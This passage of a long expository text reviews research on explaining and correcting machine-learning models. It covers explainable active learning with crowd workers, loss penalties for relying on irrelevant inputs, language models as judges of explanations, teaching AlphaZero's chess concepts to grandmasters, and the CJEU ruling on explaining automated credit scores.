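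Ghai, Liao and colleagues added explanations to this procedure in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020). They asked crowd workers to judge from census profiles whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The paper is also a chapter of Ghai's thesis, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023).

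The researchers analysed 36 workers in three groups of 12. The first group saw only the profile and labelled it. The second also saw the model's prediction and said whether it was right. The third also saw a bar chart of the five features that counted most, and rated the chart as well. Each bar showed a feature's weight times its value, and an extra bar showed the "base chance", the model's starting point before it added any features.

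Workers first practised on 20 profiles with the answers revealed, and their scores served as a measure of task knowledge. Each worker then taught two versions of the model, in random order. The early version had been trained on only two labelled profiles and was right 50% to 55% of the time. The late version had also been trained on 200 correctly labelled profiles and was right about 80% of the time. Workers labelled 20 profiles for each version, and the program retrained the model after every label. After each version, they rated their trust in the model, their satisfaction and their mental effort on five-point scales.

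The first figure in each cell is for the early model and the second is for the late one.

| Workers saw | Trust | Effort | Satisfaction | Agreement with model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 3.14 / 3.00 | 2.08 / 2.25 | 4.23 / 4.18 | 55% / 48% | 67% / 54% |
| Profile and prediction | 3.83 / 2.71 | 2.71 / 2.67 | 3.69 / 3.63 | 58% / 56% | 62% / 59% |
| Profile, prediction and chart | 2.42 / 2.99 | 3.00 / 3.14 | 3.31 / 3.35 | 63% / 60% | 63% / 55% |

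The charts did not make the model learn faster. In all three groups, 20 labels improved the early model by 12 to 14 points and barely changed the late one.

The charts did help workers judge how good the model was. Workers who saw them trusted the late model, which was better, more than the early one, while workers who saw only predictions trusted the early model more. Trust in the late model was almost the same with charts as with profiles alone, so the charts mostly lowered trust in the early model. This could help someone decide when to stop labelling, which is hard to judge without seeing what the model has learned.

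### Labels pulled towards the model's guess

Ghai and colleagues found that, compared with seeing the prediction alone, the charts made workers with high practice scores label more accurately and those with low scores less accurately (p = 0.03). The researchers had expected the charts to help workers with little task knowledge most. The charts also made workers with low scores more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong (p = 0.05), which is a form of anchoring. This fits the earlier finding by Chen, Feng and colleagues that people agreed with predictions more often when they couldn't see what the features meant.

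Anchoring is especially harmful in active learning because the program selects cases where the model's prediction is little better than chance, and a worker who copies that prediction adds no new information. The researchers found no significant damage to the model, but 20 labels may be too few for damage to appear.

The evidence is also weak, because splitting 12 workers into high and low scorers leaves about six in each half, and the researchers tested several such combinations. Their other findings about individual differences are uncertain for the same reasons. Explanations lowered satisfaction only among people with a low need for cognition, meaning they like effortful thinking less. This trait also affected the results of cognitive forcing. Explanations increased mental effort only among people who knew something about AI, perhaps because those workers studied the charts more carefully.

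To reduce anchoring, Ghai and colleagues suggest asking workers for their own label first, or showing them part of the explanation without the prediction. Workers who label first could still comment on the chart afterwards.

Those comments may be the best reason to show explanations to people who label data. The 12 workers with charts wrote 258 comments over 480 profiles, of which 142 contained usable feedback:

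| Type of feedback | Comments |
|---|---|
| Change how much a feature counts | 81 |
| Remove or add a feature, or reverse its direction | 28 |
| Rank or compare several features | 12 |
| Consider features in combination | 10 |
| Question how the model adds the features up | 6 |
| Note a change in the explanation over time | 5 |

Workers who saw predictions without charts wrote mostly about the person's job, although the job was not always the feature that counted most. The charts led workers to comment on a wider range of features, such as marital status ("Too much weight put into being married"). But in a typical comment, a worker wrote that one feature should count more or less, without saying by how much.

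Some comments also showed a weakness of the charts. One worker complained that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000", yet the model had predicted a lower income because the negative base chance outweighed the other bars.

### Turning a correction into training data

A learning algorithm cannot use a comment like the one about marriage until someone translates it into a form the algorithm accepts. CAIPI, the method in Teso and Kersting's *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), turns the comment into new examples. It picks an uncertain case and shows the person the model's prediction with an explanation from LIME. LIME alters parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a short weighted sum to the results.

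What the person does next depends on what is wrong:

- If the prediction and the explanation are both right, the person does nothing.
- If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label.
- If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have counted.

Letting people correct a model that makes the right prediction for a bad reason is new. In ordinary active learning, a person who sees a correct prediction has nothing to correct.

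Suppose a network correctly labels a photo of a Viceroy butterfly, but the explanation highlights the willow leaf underneath. The worker marks the leaf as irrelevant. The program then makes copies of the photo, say five for each marked part, replaces the leaf in each copy with something else, and labels every copy "Viceroy". It adds the copies to the training data and retrains the network. Because the leaf now varies while the label stays the same, the leaf becomes a less reliable clue than the black line on the wing.

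This works with any kind of model, because the correction changes only the data. But a worker who mistakenly marked the black line would produce five copies of the Viceroy without it, and the network would learn to ignore the one feature that matters. In Ghai and colleagues' experiment, the workers with the least task knowledge were the most likely to accept a bad prediction, so a company that collects corrections from a crowd should probably test its workers' knowledge first.

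Teso and Kersting report that corrections improved both predictions and explanations in their experiments with text and images. They also warn that early explanations can be arbitrarily bad and confuse people, so they suggest showing explanations only after some rounds of labelling. Ghai and colleagues, however, found their charts most useful for showing people how poor the early model was, and waiting would lose that benefit. A compromise would be to show early explanations to the person who decides whether to use the model and hide them from the people who label the data.

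People can also edit a model more directly. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) introduced explanatory debugging, in which the system explains each prediction to users and they explain their corrections to it. The prototype classified text, and users could add or remove keywords and change how much each one counted. Compared with a traditional system, the prototype increased participants' understanding of the model by 52% and let them correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

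Text may be an unusually favourable case. Ghai points out that most people can name words that suggest an article is about baseball, but would struggle to rank the columns in a table of job applicants. Ghai also cites a warning about "local decision pitfalls", in which people adjust a few features to fix the cases in front of them and make the model worse on others.

### Penalising a model for the wrong reasons

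A correction can also change how the program scores a model during training. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term to the loss that grows when the model relies on anything a person has marked as irrelevant. In simplified form, it is:

Loss = error + λ₁ × Σ (A × gradient)² + λ₂ × Σ weight²

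The error is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights. In the new middle term, A is 1 for every input a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for every other input. The gradient measures how quickly the model's output, here the sum of the log probabilities of all possible answers, changes as each input changes. λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each penalty counts.

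For a small example, suppose a butterfly model has two yes-or-no inputs, whether the wing has a black line and whether there is a willow leaf. All the Viceroys in the training photos have both, and all the Monarchs have neither. Two possible models are:

Score A = −2 + 2 × line + 4 × leaf

Score B = −2 + 6 × line

Models A and B both give every Viceroy a score of 4 and every Monarch a score of −2, which correspond to 98% and 12% probabilities of being a Viceroy, so no test on similar photos could distinguish the models. But if a photo shows a Monarch on a willow leaf, model A gives it an 88% chance of being a Viceroy, while model B still gives it 12%.

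Now a worker marks the leaf as irrelevant in one photo of a Viceroy. In a model with two classes like this one, the gradient is the input's weight times (1 − 2p), where p is the probability of a Viceroy. For the leaf in model A, that is 4 × (1 − 2 × 0.982) = −3.86, and its square is 14.9. With λ₁ = 0.001 and λ₂ = 0.0001, the loss for this photo is:

| | Error | Penalty for large weights | Penalty for using the leaf | Loss |
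|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Model B | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.022 |

Without the worker's mark, model A would have a slightly lower loss because it spreads its weight over two inputs. With the mark, the model that uses the wing has the lower loss, so training favours it.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. A network that scored 96% on ordinary digits fell to 55% on this test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, it recovered its ordinary accuracy.

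Another test used tiny coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules. The network always learned the same one. Marking the pixels behind that rule in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made it learn the other rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every batch of training data included some of them.

No crowd worker made these marks, since the researchers had planted the misleading squares themselves and knew exactly where they were. They acknowledge that people find individual pixels hard to interpret and mark, and they used a penalty instead of deleting the marked inputs partly because people's marks may be imprecise.

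Their paper also offers a method for when nobody knows what to mark. It trains one model, penalises the next for relying on the same inputs, and repeats, so that an expert can choose among models that are accurate for different reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already recovered the ordinary accuracy. Choosing between finished models may be easier for an expert than marking thousands of images, but the researchers did not test this with experts.

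Workers also cannot make every correction by marking inputs as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues describe a model of patients with pneumonia that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Patients with asthma are at greater risk, but they had received better care, so the data made them look safer. A doctor who marked asthma as irrelevant would remove the dangerous rule but also lose a real warning sign. The right correction is to reverse the feature's effect, so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The workers in Ghai and colleagues' study asked for such reversals, and more often for changes in how much a feature counted. Neither CAIPI nor the basic form of the penalty can accept these requests.

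### Reasons written alongside labels

Workers can give their own reasons, called rationales, when they label a case, instead of correcting the model's explanation. In text classification, a rationale is often the sentence or phrase that justifies the label. Teso and Kersting cite earlier studies in which people found rationales easy to provide, sometimes easier than labels.

A rationale can contain much more information than a label. If a worker highlights the line on a Viceroy's wing, a program can treat everything else in the photo as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues simulated this with their coloured images. When they marked every pixel as irrelevant except those behind one of the rules, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. This is probably close to the largest reduction possible, because the images had only 25 pixels and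 the marks were perfect. An incomplete rationale could do harm, since the program would penalise the model for using relevant parts the worker forgot to highlight.

Explanations can also help an employer check the labels. Ghai and colleagues found that workers rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of incorrect ones (p < 0.01). Even when workers rejected a prediction, they tended to rate its explanation higher if the prediction was correct. This second pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but it suggests a simple check. If a worker rejects a prediction but approves of its explanation, a second worker could look at the case.

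Ghai has also proposed asking workers to rank features by importance each time they label a case. The program would train several models and compare their predictions and explanations with the worker's ranking when choosing which case to ask about next.

The experiments paid workers for this effort in different ways. Ghai and colleagues paid $4 for 20 to 40 minutes, which is $6 to $12 an hour. Every group received the same amount, although one also had to read and rate charts. The only bonus, $2 for the top 10% of workers, depended on accurate labels, so nobody earned extra for a useful comment. Unsurprisingly, given those terms, 45% of the comments contained no usable feedback. Hong, Lee and colleagues ensured a rate of $15 an hour and promised bonuses of $2 and $3 for training a more robust model. Neither study compared rates of pay, so they don't show how much more a company would have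 to pay to get good reasons from workers, or whether paying more would improve those reasons.

### Language models as judges of explanations

Crowd workers also judge explanations so that researchers can learn which kind works best. Experiments that measure what people do with an explanation are slow and expensive. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) asked whether multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, could replace the human participants.

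The researchers adapted five earlier studies of people and ran them on 14 language models. They expected the models to put the explanations in the same order as people did, but not to get the same scores. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Purpose of the explanation | What the language models did | Average correlation (95% interval) |
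|---|---|---|
| Attracting interest | Rated how likely they were to see a film | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) |
| Teaching | Answered new questions after studying examples | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) |
| Guiding reliance | Predicted incomes with or without a model's advice | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) |
| Improving a model | Changed training data or settings to raise accuracy | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) |
| Recourse | Rated plans for getting a loan after a refusal | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) |

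The overall average was 0.65. The best model, GPT-5 mini, averaged 0.88 and the worst, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 0.31.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the studies of teaching, reliance and model improvement each compared only three conditions. Of the six possible orders, one gives a correlation of 1 and two give 0.5, so a random order has a 50% chance of scoring at least 0.5. In the teaching study, eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly, more than expected by chance, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

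The human rankings are uncertain too. In the teaching study, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither. Kenny and colleagues treat this order as fixed, so their intervals don't account for the chance that a new group of people would produce a different order.

A language model should rank two kinds of explanation in the same order as people do when its errors for the two differ by less than the gap between the human scores. If it scores 20 points higher than people with both counterfactual and causal explanations, the order stays the same. If it scores 20 points higher with counterfactual explanations but 23 points higher with causal ones, the order reverses, because the three-point difference is larger than the 2.2-point gap between the human scores. A language model is therefore more reliable for comparing very different explanations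 than for choosing between two similar ones, which is where a researcher would most want help.

The study of model improvement is the closest to correcting models. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals edited training data using one of three dashboards, and those who saw information about both the data and the model achieved the greatest accuracy. Twelve of the 14 language models gave rankings that correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five had intervals entirely above zero. Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both scored −0.5. Kenny and colleagues found that the language models had difficulty interpreting the information and using feedback from earlier attempts.

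Their analysis also suggests that about 100 responses are enough for a stable ranking. On average, samples of that size reproduced 93.4% of the comparisons in a model's full results. But this only measures how consistent a language model's rankings are, and a model could give the same wrong ranking every time.

Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to narrow down candidate explanations before testing the best ones on people, not to replace those tests. They note that repeated answers from one language model do not reproduce the differences between people. In Ghai and colleagues' study, the same charts seem to have helped workers who knew the task and misled those who didn't. An employer choosing explanations for a crowd would need to know about that difference, but an average ranking from a language model would hide it.

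## Teaching chess grandmasters what AlphaZero has learned

People can correct a model only where they understand the task better than it does, and few such areas remain in chess. Programs have outplayed the best humans since the 1990s. Players mostly learn from these programs by asking for the best move in a particular position, which doesn't explain why the move is best. AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from it that apply to many positions and that even world champions lack. They then tested whether four champions could learn these ideas.

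AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position, suggests promising moves and estimates which side is likely to win. The search uses these suggestions to play out possible continuations, called lines, and picks the move that starts the best one.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from the network's internal activity. Schut and colleagues wanted to find what the network had learned beyond those concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found signs that strong networks do contain something beyond human concepts. It studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level, whose early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but whose deeper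 layers did so with only 50% to 65%. A layer without familiar concepts doesn't necessarily contain useful new ones, so Schut and colleagues needed a way to separate ideas from noise.

### Finding a direction in the network's activity

Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a set of weights, one for each activation. The weighted sum of the activations should be higher when the concept is present. Other researchers have found many known concepts this way, but the method will miss any concept that the network stores in a more complicated form.

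The researchers looked for ideas in positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. An idea that distinguishes them probably appeared late in training, so it is likely to be advanced.

For each position, the researchers compared the line that AlphaZero chose with lines that its search had rejected. They looked for weights v that satisfy

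v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after move t of the chosen and the rejected line. If a line's purpose is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way. Many sets of weights can satisfy these conditions. The method takes the one whose weights have the smallest total size, ignoring plus and minus signs, because this sets most of the weights to zero and leaves a simpler concept.

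Suppose a layer had only three activations and each line lasted two moves:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| After move 2 | 4, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, −1, 0 |

We also require the chosen line to score at least 1 point higher each time, which rules out the useless answer in which every weight is zero. The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the chosen line scores of 1.5 and 2 and the rejected line scores of 0.5 and 1. The concept is then whatever the first activation responds to.

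A real layer is much larger. One of the two layers the researchers searched has 16,384 activations, and a direction with that many weights can easily fit one position by accident. The researchers added conditions from rejected lines that branch off later, but most of the directions they found were still useless.

### Keeping the concepts that are teachable and new

To test a direction, the researchers collected other positions, which they call prototypes, where the direction also separated the chosen line from a rejected one. They then tried to teach the concept to a student network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to imitate the finished program's preferences on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

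Studying any positions from a stronger player's games might help a student, so the researchers trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The copy that studied prototypes improved faster on new prototypes. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. Filtering the concepts with this test removed 97.6% of them.

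Another filter removed concepts that human games already contain. The researchers fed positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games into the network and counted the independent directions that the activations from each set covered. In the large layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions of each set, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of all the concepts passed both filters.

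The novelty filter compares games, so it may pass ideas that grandmasters understand but avoid because they are too risky to play under time pressure. The champions solved a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, so at least some of the ideas were already within their reach.

### Four champions and thirteen concepts

The four participants were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with no overlap between players, so the study covered 13 in all. For each concept, a player first solved four puzzles, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally solved four new ones. The researchers randomly assigned which puzzles came before the teaching and which came after. AlphaZero's lines were the only explanation the players received, because the researchers did not describe the concepts or say which puzzles shared a concept.

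Schut and colleagues say that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, a figure that seems to count the repeated ones twice. The published results are:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |

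The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gave the fourth player's final score as 44%, or 7 out of 16. The published version counts 15 puzzles, which makes the score 47%, but its table still shows a rise of 6 points.

All the grandmasters improved, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average matches the table, but the standard error seems too small. If the gains were whole puzzles that added up to 11, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, the average gain would still be more than two and a half times its standard error, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement. A cruder test that only compares the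 eight rises with the two falls gives p = 0.11.

A real improvement could also have causes other than learning the concepts, and the study had no control group to rule them out. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising solutions, a player may start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that champions search for unobvious moves anyway. The lines also showed players which moves counted as correct, so some of the gain might have come from this feedback alone, as can happen when people work alongside a model.

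A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. This test is narrow because a player who understood the idea but preferred another move got no credit. The preprint describes cases of overthinking, in which players mentioned AlphaZero's move and then rejected it. AlphaZero also plays as if it will find every later move, while a human with limited time might sensibly avoid a line that needs ten precise moves in a row.

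### One concept learned and one not

On one concept, a grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles but two of the four later ones. In one of the first four, the grandmaster moved a white bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre, while AlphaZero moved it to g5. If Black chases the bishop away by pushing a pawn to h6, it goes back to e3, so White seems to have gained nothing.

But the pawn's move has weakened the squares around Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, which players usually value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White stands better after this exchange with the pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

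Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. The players were surprised to see them combined, and to see the sacrifice serve a long-term plan instead of an immediate attack. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero quietly improved its queen's position and later gave up a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the pawn push "not natural".

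Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term or defensive goals. They warn that this description may be incomplete, and admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Comparing the concept's direction with those of known concepts helped a little, linking it with gaining space and recapturing pieces.

The preprint also describes a concept that the grandmaster did not learn, which favoured space (room for the pieces to move) over material (the pieces themselves). The concept may have been difficult because players learn early to count material. Schut and colleagues suggest more generally that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, whereas AlphaZero gives less weight to material. But four puzzles are too few to show whether people can't learn the concept or this player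 just didn't learn it that day.

### Ultra-strong machine learning

Donald Michie, an early machine-learning researcher, proposed a demanding standard for this kind of teaching in the 1980s. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Michie's three levels of learning system. A weak system gets better at a task with more data. A strong one also presents what it has learned in a form people can read. An ultra-strong one teaches people its rule, so that they do better at the task than they would by studying the data alone.

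Later researchers turned this into a measurement, which Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, write in essence as:

Effect of explanation = accuracy after studying examples with the explanation − accuracy after studying the examples alone

Both figures are for new cases. A negative result means that people would have been better off without the explanation.

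The AlphaZero study doesn't measure this effect, because it compares the players' scores with their own earlier ones. To meet Michie's standard, it would need a comparison group of equally strong grandmasters who spent the same time on the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines. Such a group would be hard to find, because few people have held a world title.

### Explanations that helped and explanations that harmed

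Ai and colleagues could recruit a comparison group because they taught a much easier game. The Island Game has three islands with three territories each, and every territory contains one or more resources. Two players take turns claiming territories, and the first to hold a whole island or three of the same resource wins. The game is equivalent to noughts and crosses, which the researchers had used in earlier trials. Explanations had no consistent effect in those trials, partly because many adults already played noughts and crosses well.

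A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers translated them into text and pictures. The rules depend on pairs. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three things needed to win and the third is still free. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one pair.

A player can win in three moves by creating exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block, provided the position after the block allows a win in two. To use this rule, the player has to imagine the opponent's reply and then apply the rule for winning in two moves to the resulting position.

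The main analysis covered 58 online workers with middling scores on an initial test. Everyone trained on nine positions and learned which of two moves was right. Half also saw an explanation of why that move worked and the other didn't. The final test had 15 positions, five for each length of win.

- For wins in one move, the explanations made no clear difference.
- For wins in two moves, the explained group did better than the others (p = 0.028).
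- For wins in three moves, the explained group did worse after the explanations (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this with what they call a cognitive window. To help, a rule must be short enough to learn and take less effort to use than solving the problem without it. The explanation for one move saved no effort, since it was only an instruction to make the winning move. With the rule for two moves, people could count pairs instead of searching through the opponent's replies. The rule for three moves was too long, and the researchers think people learned only part of it. Someone who remembers to create one pair but forgets to check what follows could easily do worse than someone who works out the position from scratch.

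The window plausibly explains these results, but they don't test it independently. The researchers used written answers from the same experiment to estimate how long a rule people could learn, then used that estimate to explain the scores. A further test with university students was too small to help, as only two of the nine students in its main analysis had learned without explanations.

When the researchers asked workers to describe their strategy for winning in two moves, only 2 of 37 answers from people who had seen explanations were of high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from people who had not. So people can get better at using a rule without being able to state it, and a test that asked learners to repeat the explanation would not have measured most of the benefit.

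Teachers can also break a long rule into parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight. The target method, merge sort, repeatedly combines small sorted groups into larger ones. Learners sorted better when they learned to merge two groups before they tried to sort, and some rediscovered the general strategy. Explanations of merging also helped them adopt better sorting strategies later. The Island Game experiment covered wins of all three lengths in one short session, so a slower course might have made the longest rule learnable.

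### Explanations written by language models

In these experiments, researchers had to write templates that turned a program's rules into readable text, and each new subject needed new templates. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* tested whether language models could do this work, using the subject of how to choose good tests when looking for a fault. If any one of eight parts in a circuit might be broken, a test that splits them four and four always leaves four parts to check, while one that splits them one and seven usually leaves seven. The even split provides one bit of information on average, and the uneven split about 0.54.

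A program learned this strategy from examples. Two language models then described its rules in plain English, and a third combined their descriptions into an explanation. Three models scored the candidate explanations for qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail. The researchers read the top quarter and made the final choice. Their review was necessary because, for one task, several explanations with high scores made the serious mistake of ignoring the structure of the circuit.

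The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. All of them trained on circuits: 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. Participants then chose tests in 15 new problems, five about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three types. Participants were scored on how much information their chosen tests would provide.

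The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first problem. On circuits, those given expert explanations scored higher than those given none (p = 0.046) and those given the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). The language models' explanations again made no difference.

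The experts' texts were short and focused on the rule for choosing a test, while the language models' texts were longer and more elaborate. This is consistent with the cognitive window. But the expert explanations showed an advantage only in an unplanned analysis of part of the sample, and they didn't produce a significant benefit across all participants either. The overall result might therefore be due more to the difficulty of teaching this strategy in one session than to a weakness of language models. The models also date from early 2025, and learners could not ask them questions.

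The scoring failed more clearly. The models acting as judges preferred explanations written by language models to the researchers' templates from earlier experiments, including those for the Island Game. The Island Game templates had helped people win in two moves, yet the judges marked them down for lacking context and depth. Nobody has tested the language models' Island Game explanations on people, so they may be better. But when people studied the circuit explanations that the judges preferred, they did not measurably benefit. A company that used such scores to choose training materials could end up with long, well-written texts that teach little.

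### When nobody can check the explanation

Nobody can look at one of AlphaZero's directions and judge whether it is a sound idea, whereas researchers could calculate the best move in every position of the Island Game, and a butterfly expert can see whether a heatmap highlights the line on a Viceroy's wing. The main check left for AlphaZero's directions is whether people do better after learning from them, so how researchers measure improvement matters a great deal.

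Agreement with AlphaZero is a poor measure of whether a grandmaster has improved. If AlphaZero misjudged a certain kind of position, a grandmaster who learned its mistake, as people learned an AI's mistakes in Vicente and Matute's experiments, would agree with it more often and appear to have improved. Such mistakes are probably rare because AlphaZero is so strong at chess, but a better test would be to have grandmasters play on from the puzzle positions against a strong program, before and after the teaching, and compare the results.

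We also can't tell from improvement alone what a person has learned. A player might do better because of the concept, a different idea suggested by the same lines, or a general willingness to sacrifice pieces. Schut and colleagues dealt with this problem in the student network by comparing training on prototypes with training on random positions. They could do something similar with people, without recruiting more champions, by having each player study AlphaZero's lines for two concepts but take tests on four. If scores rose equally on all four, the player had probably learned a general habit, but if they rose only on the two taught concepts, the player had learned something more specific from the lines.

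When a grandmaster fails to learn one of AlphaZero's concepts, the failure is even harder to interpret, because the concept may be meaningless, the puzzles may be poor examples of it, or the player may have needed more time. In the Island Game, by contrast, the rule for three moves was certainly correct, so the explanation or its length must have been at fault. AlphaZero's concept is less likely to be meaningless if the student network learned it from the same kind of positions. But the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same design, so it might learn patterns that no person could.

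Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, so that they could find out why a natural move fails, which the fixed lines often didn't show. The researchers chose chess partly because progress is easier to measure there than in science or medicine. A doctor who learned a new warning sign from a model might wait years to find out whether it was real, and a fair trial would need other doctors who had studied the same scans without the model's help.

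## Reasons owed to a person refused credit

Someone refused a loan will probably want to know whether the bank used correct information, whether to dispute the refusal, and how to get a different answer next time. They may not care how lenders predict repayment, whereas a chess player who studies AlphaZero's moves wants to play better. The bank has its own interests in how it replies, so legislators and courts have set rules about what it must say.

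### A phone contract for €10 a month

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on how much a company must explain about an automated credit assessment. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated CK's creditworthiness as poor.

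CK complained to Austria's data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For decisions about contracts, Article 22(3) also gives them the right to express their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

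Dun & Bradstreet had only produced a score, and the phone company had turned CK away. The CJEU paused her case while it decided a similar one about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. In December 2023, it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Without this ruling, the agency could have said that it had decided nothing, and the phone company could have said that it did not know how the score was produced. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much an agency has to explain.

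The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment. The company had said only that it gave certain social and demographic data about CK "equal weighting", and it replied that trade secrecy allowed it to say no more. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that this explanation did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information. The city council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then took the council to court.

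The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's disclosures. She had good reason to check them, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent her showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

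The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much the GDPR requires a company to explain, whether the person must be able to verify the explanation, and what happens when it would reveal trade secrets or other people's data.

### What the company has to explain

The judges reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right. People cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, even if its system is complex.

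The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation has to be faithful. The loan officer who blamed our applicant's income would not meet this standard. If the Vienna court confirms that the result Dun & Bradstreet sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the company also has to explain why.

The CJEU also held that a company cannot satisfy the duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A bank with a large neural network could not comply by publishing its millions of weights. A bank that used our three-feature loan formula would be better placed because the formula is short, but it might still have to explain the result in words. In the apartment experiments, many people who could see a two-feature formula apparently never did the calculation.

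The explanation must at least let people understand which of their personal data the company used. The judges said the Vienna court could find it sufficient, for a credit profile like CK's, to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. They did not say which changes a company should mention.

The judges did not require the company to give CK its formula or the list of other people's scores, both of which the expert had recommended. The GDPR separately entitles her to see her own data, so she could spot a wrong date of birth. But she would struggle to detect a false account of how the company combined her data.

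### When the explanation contains a trade secret

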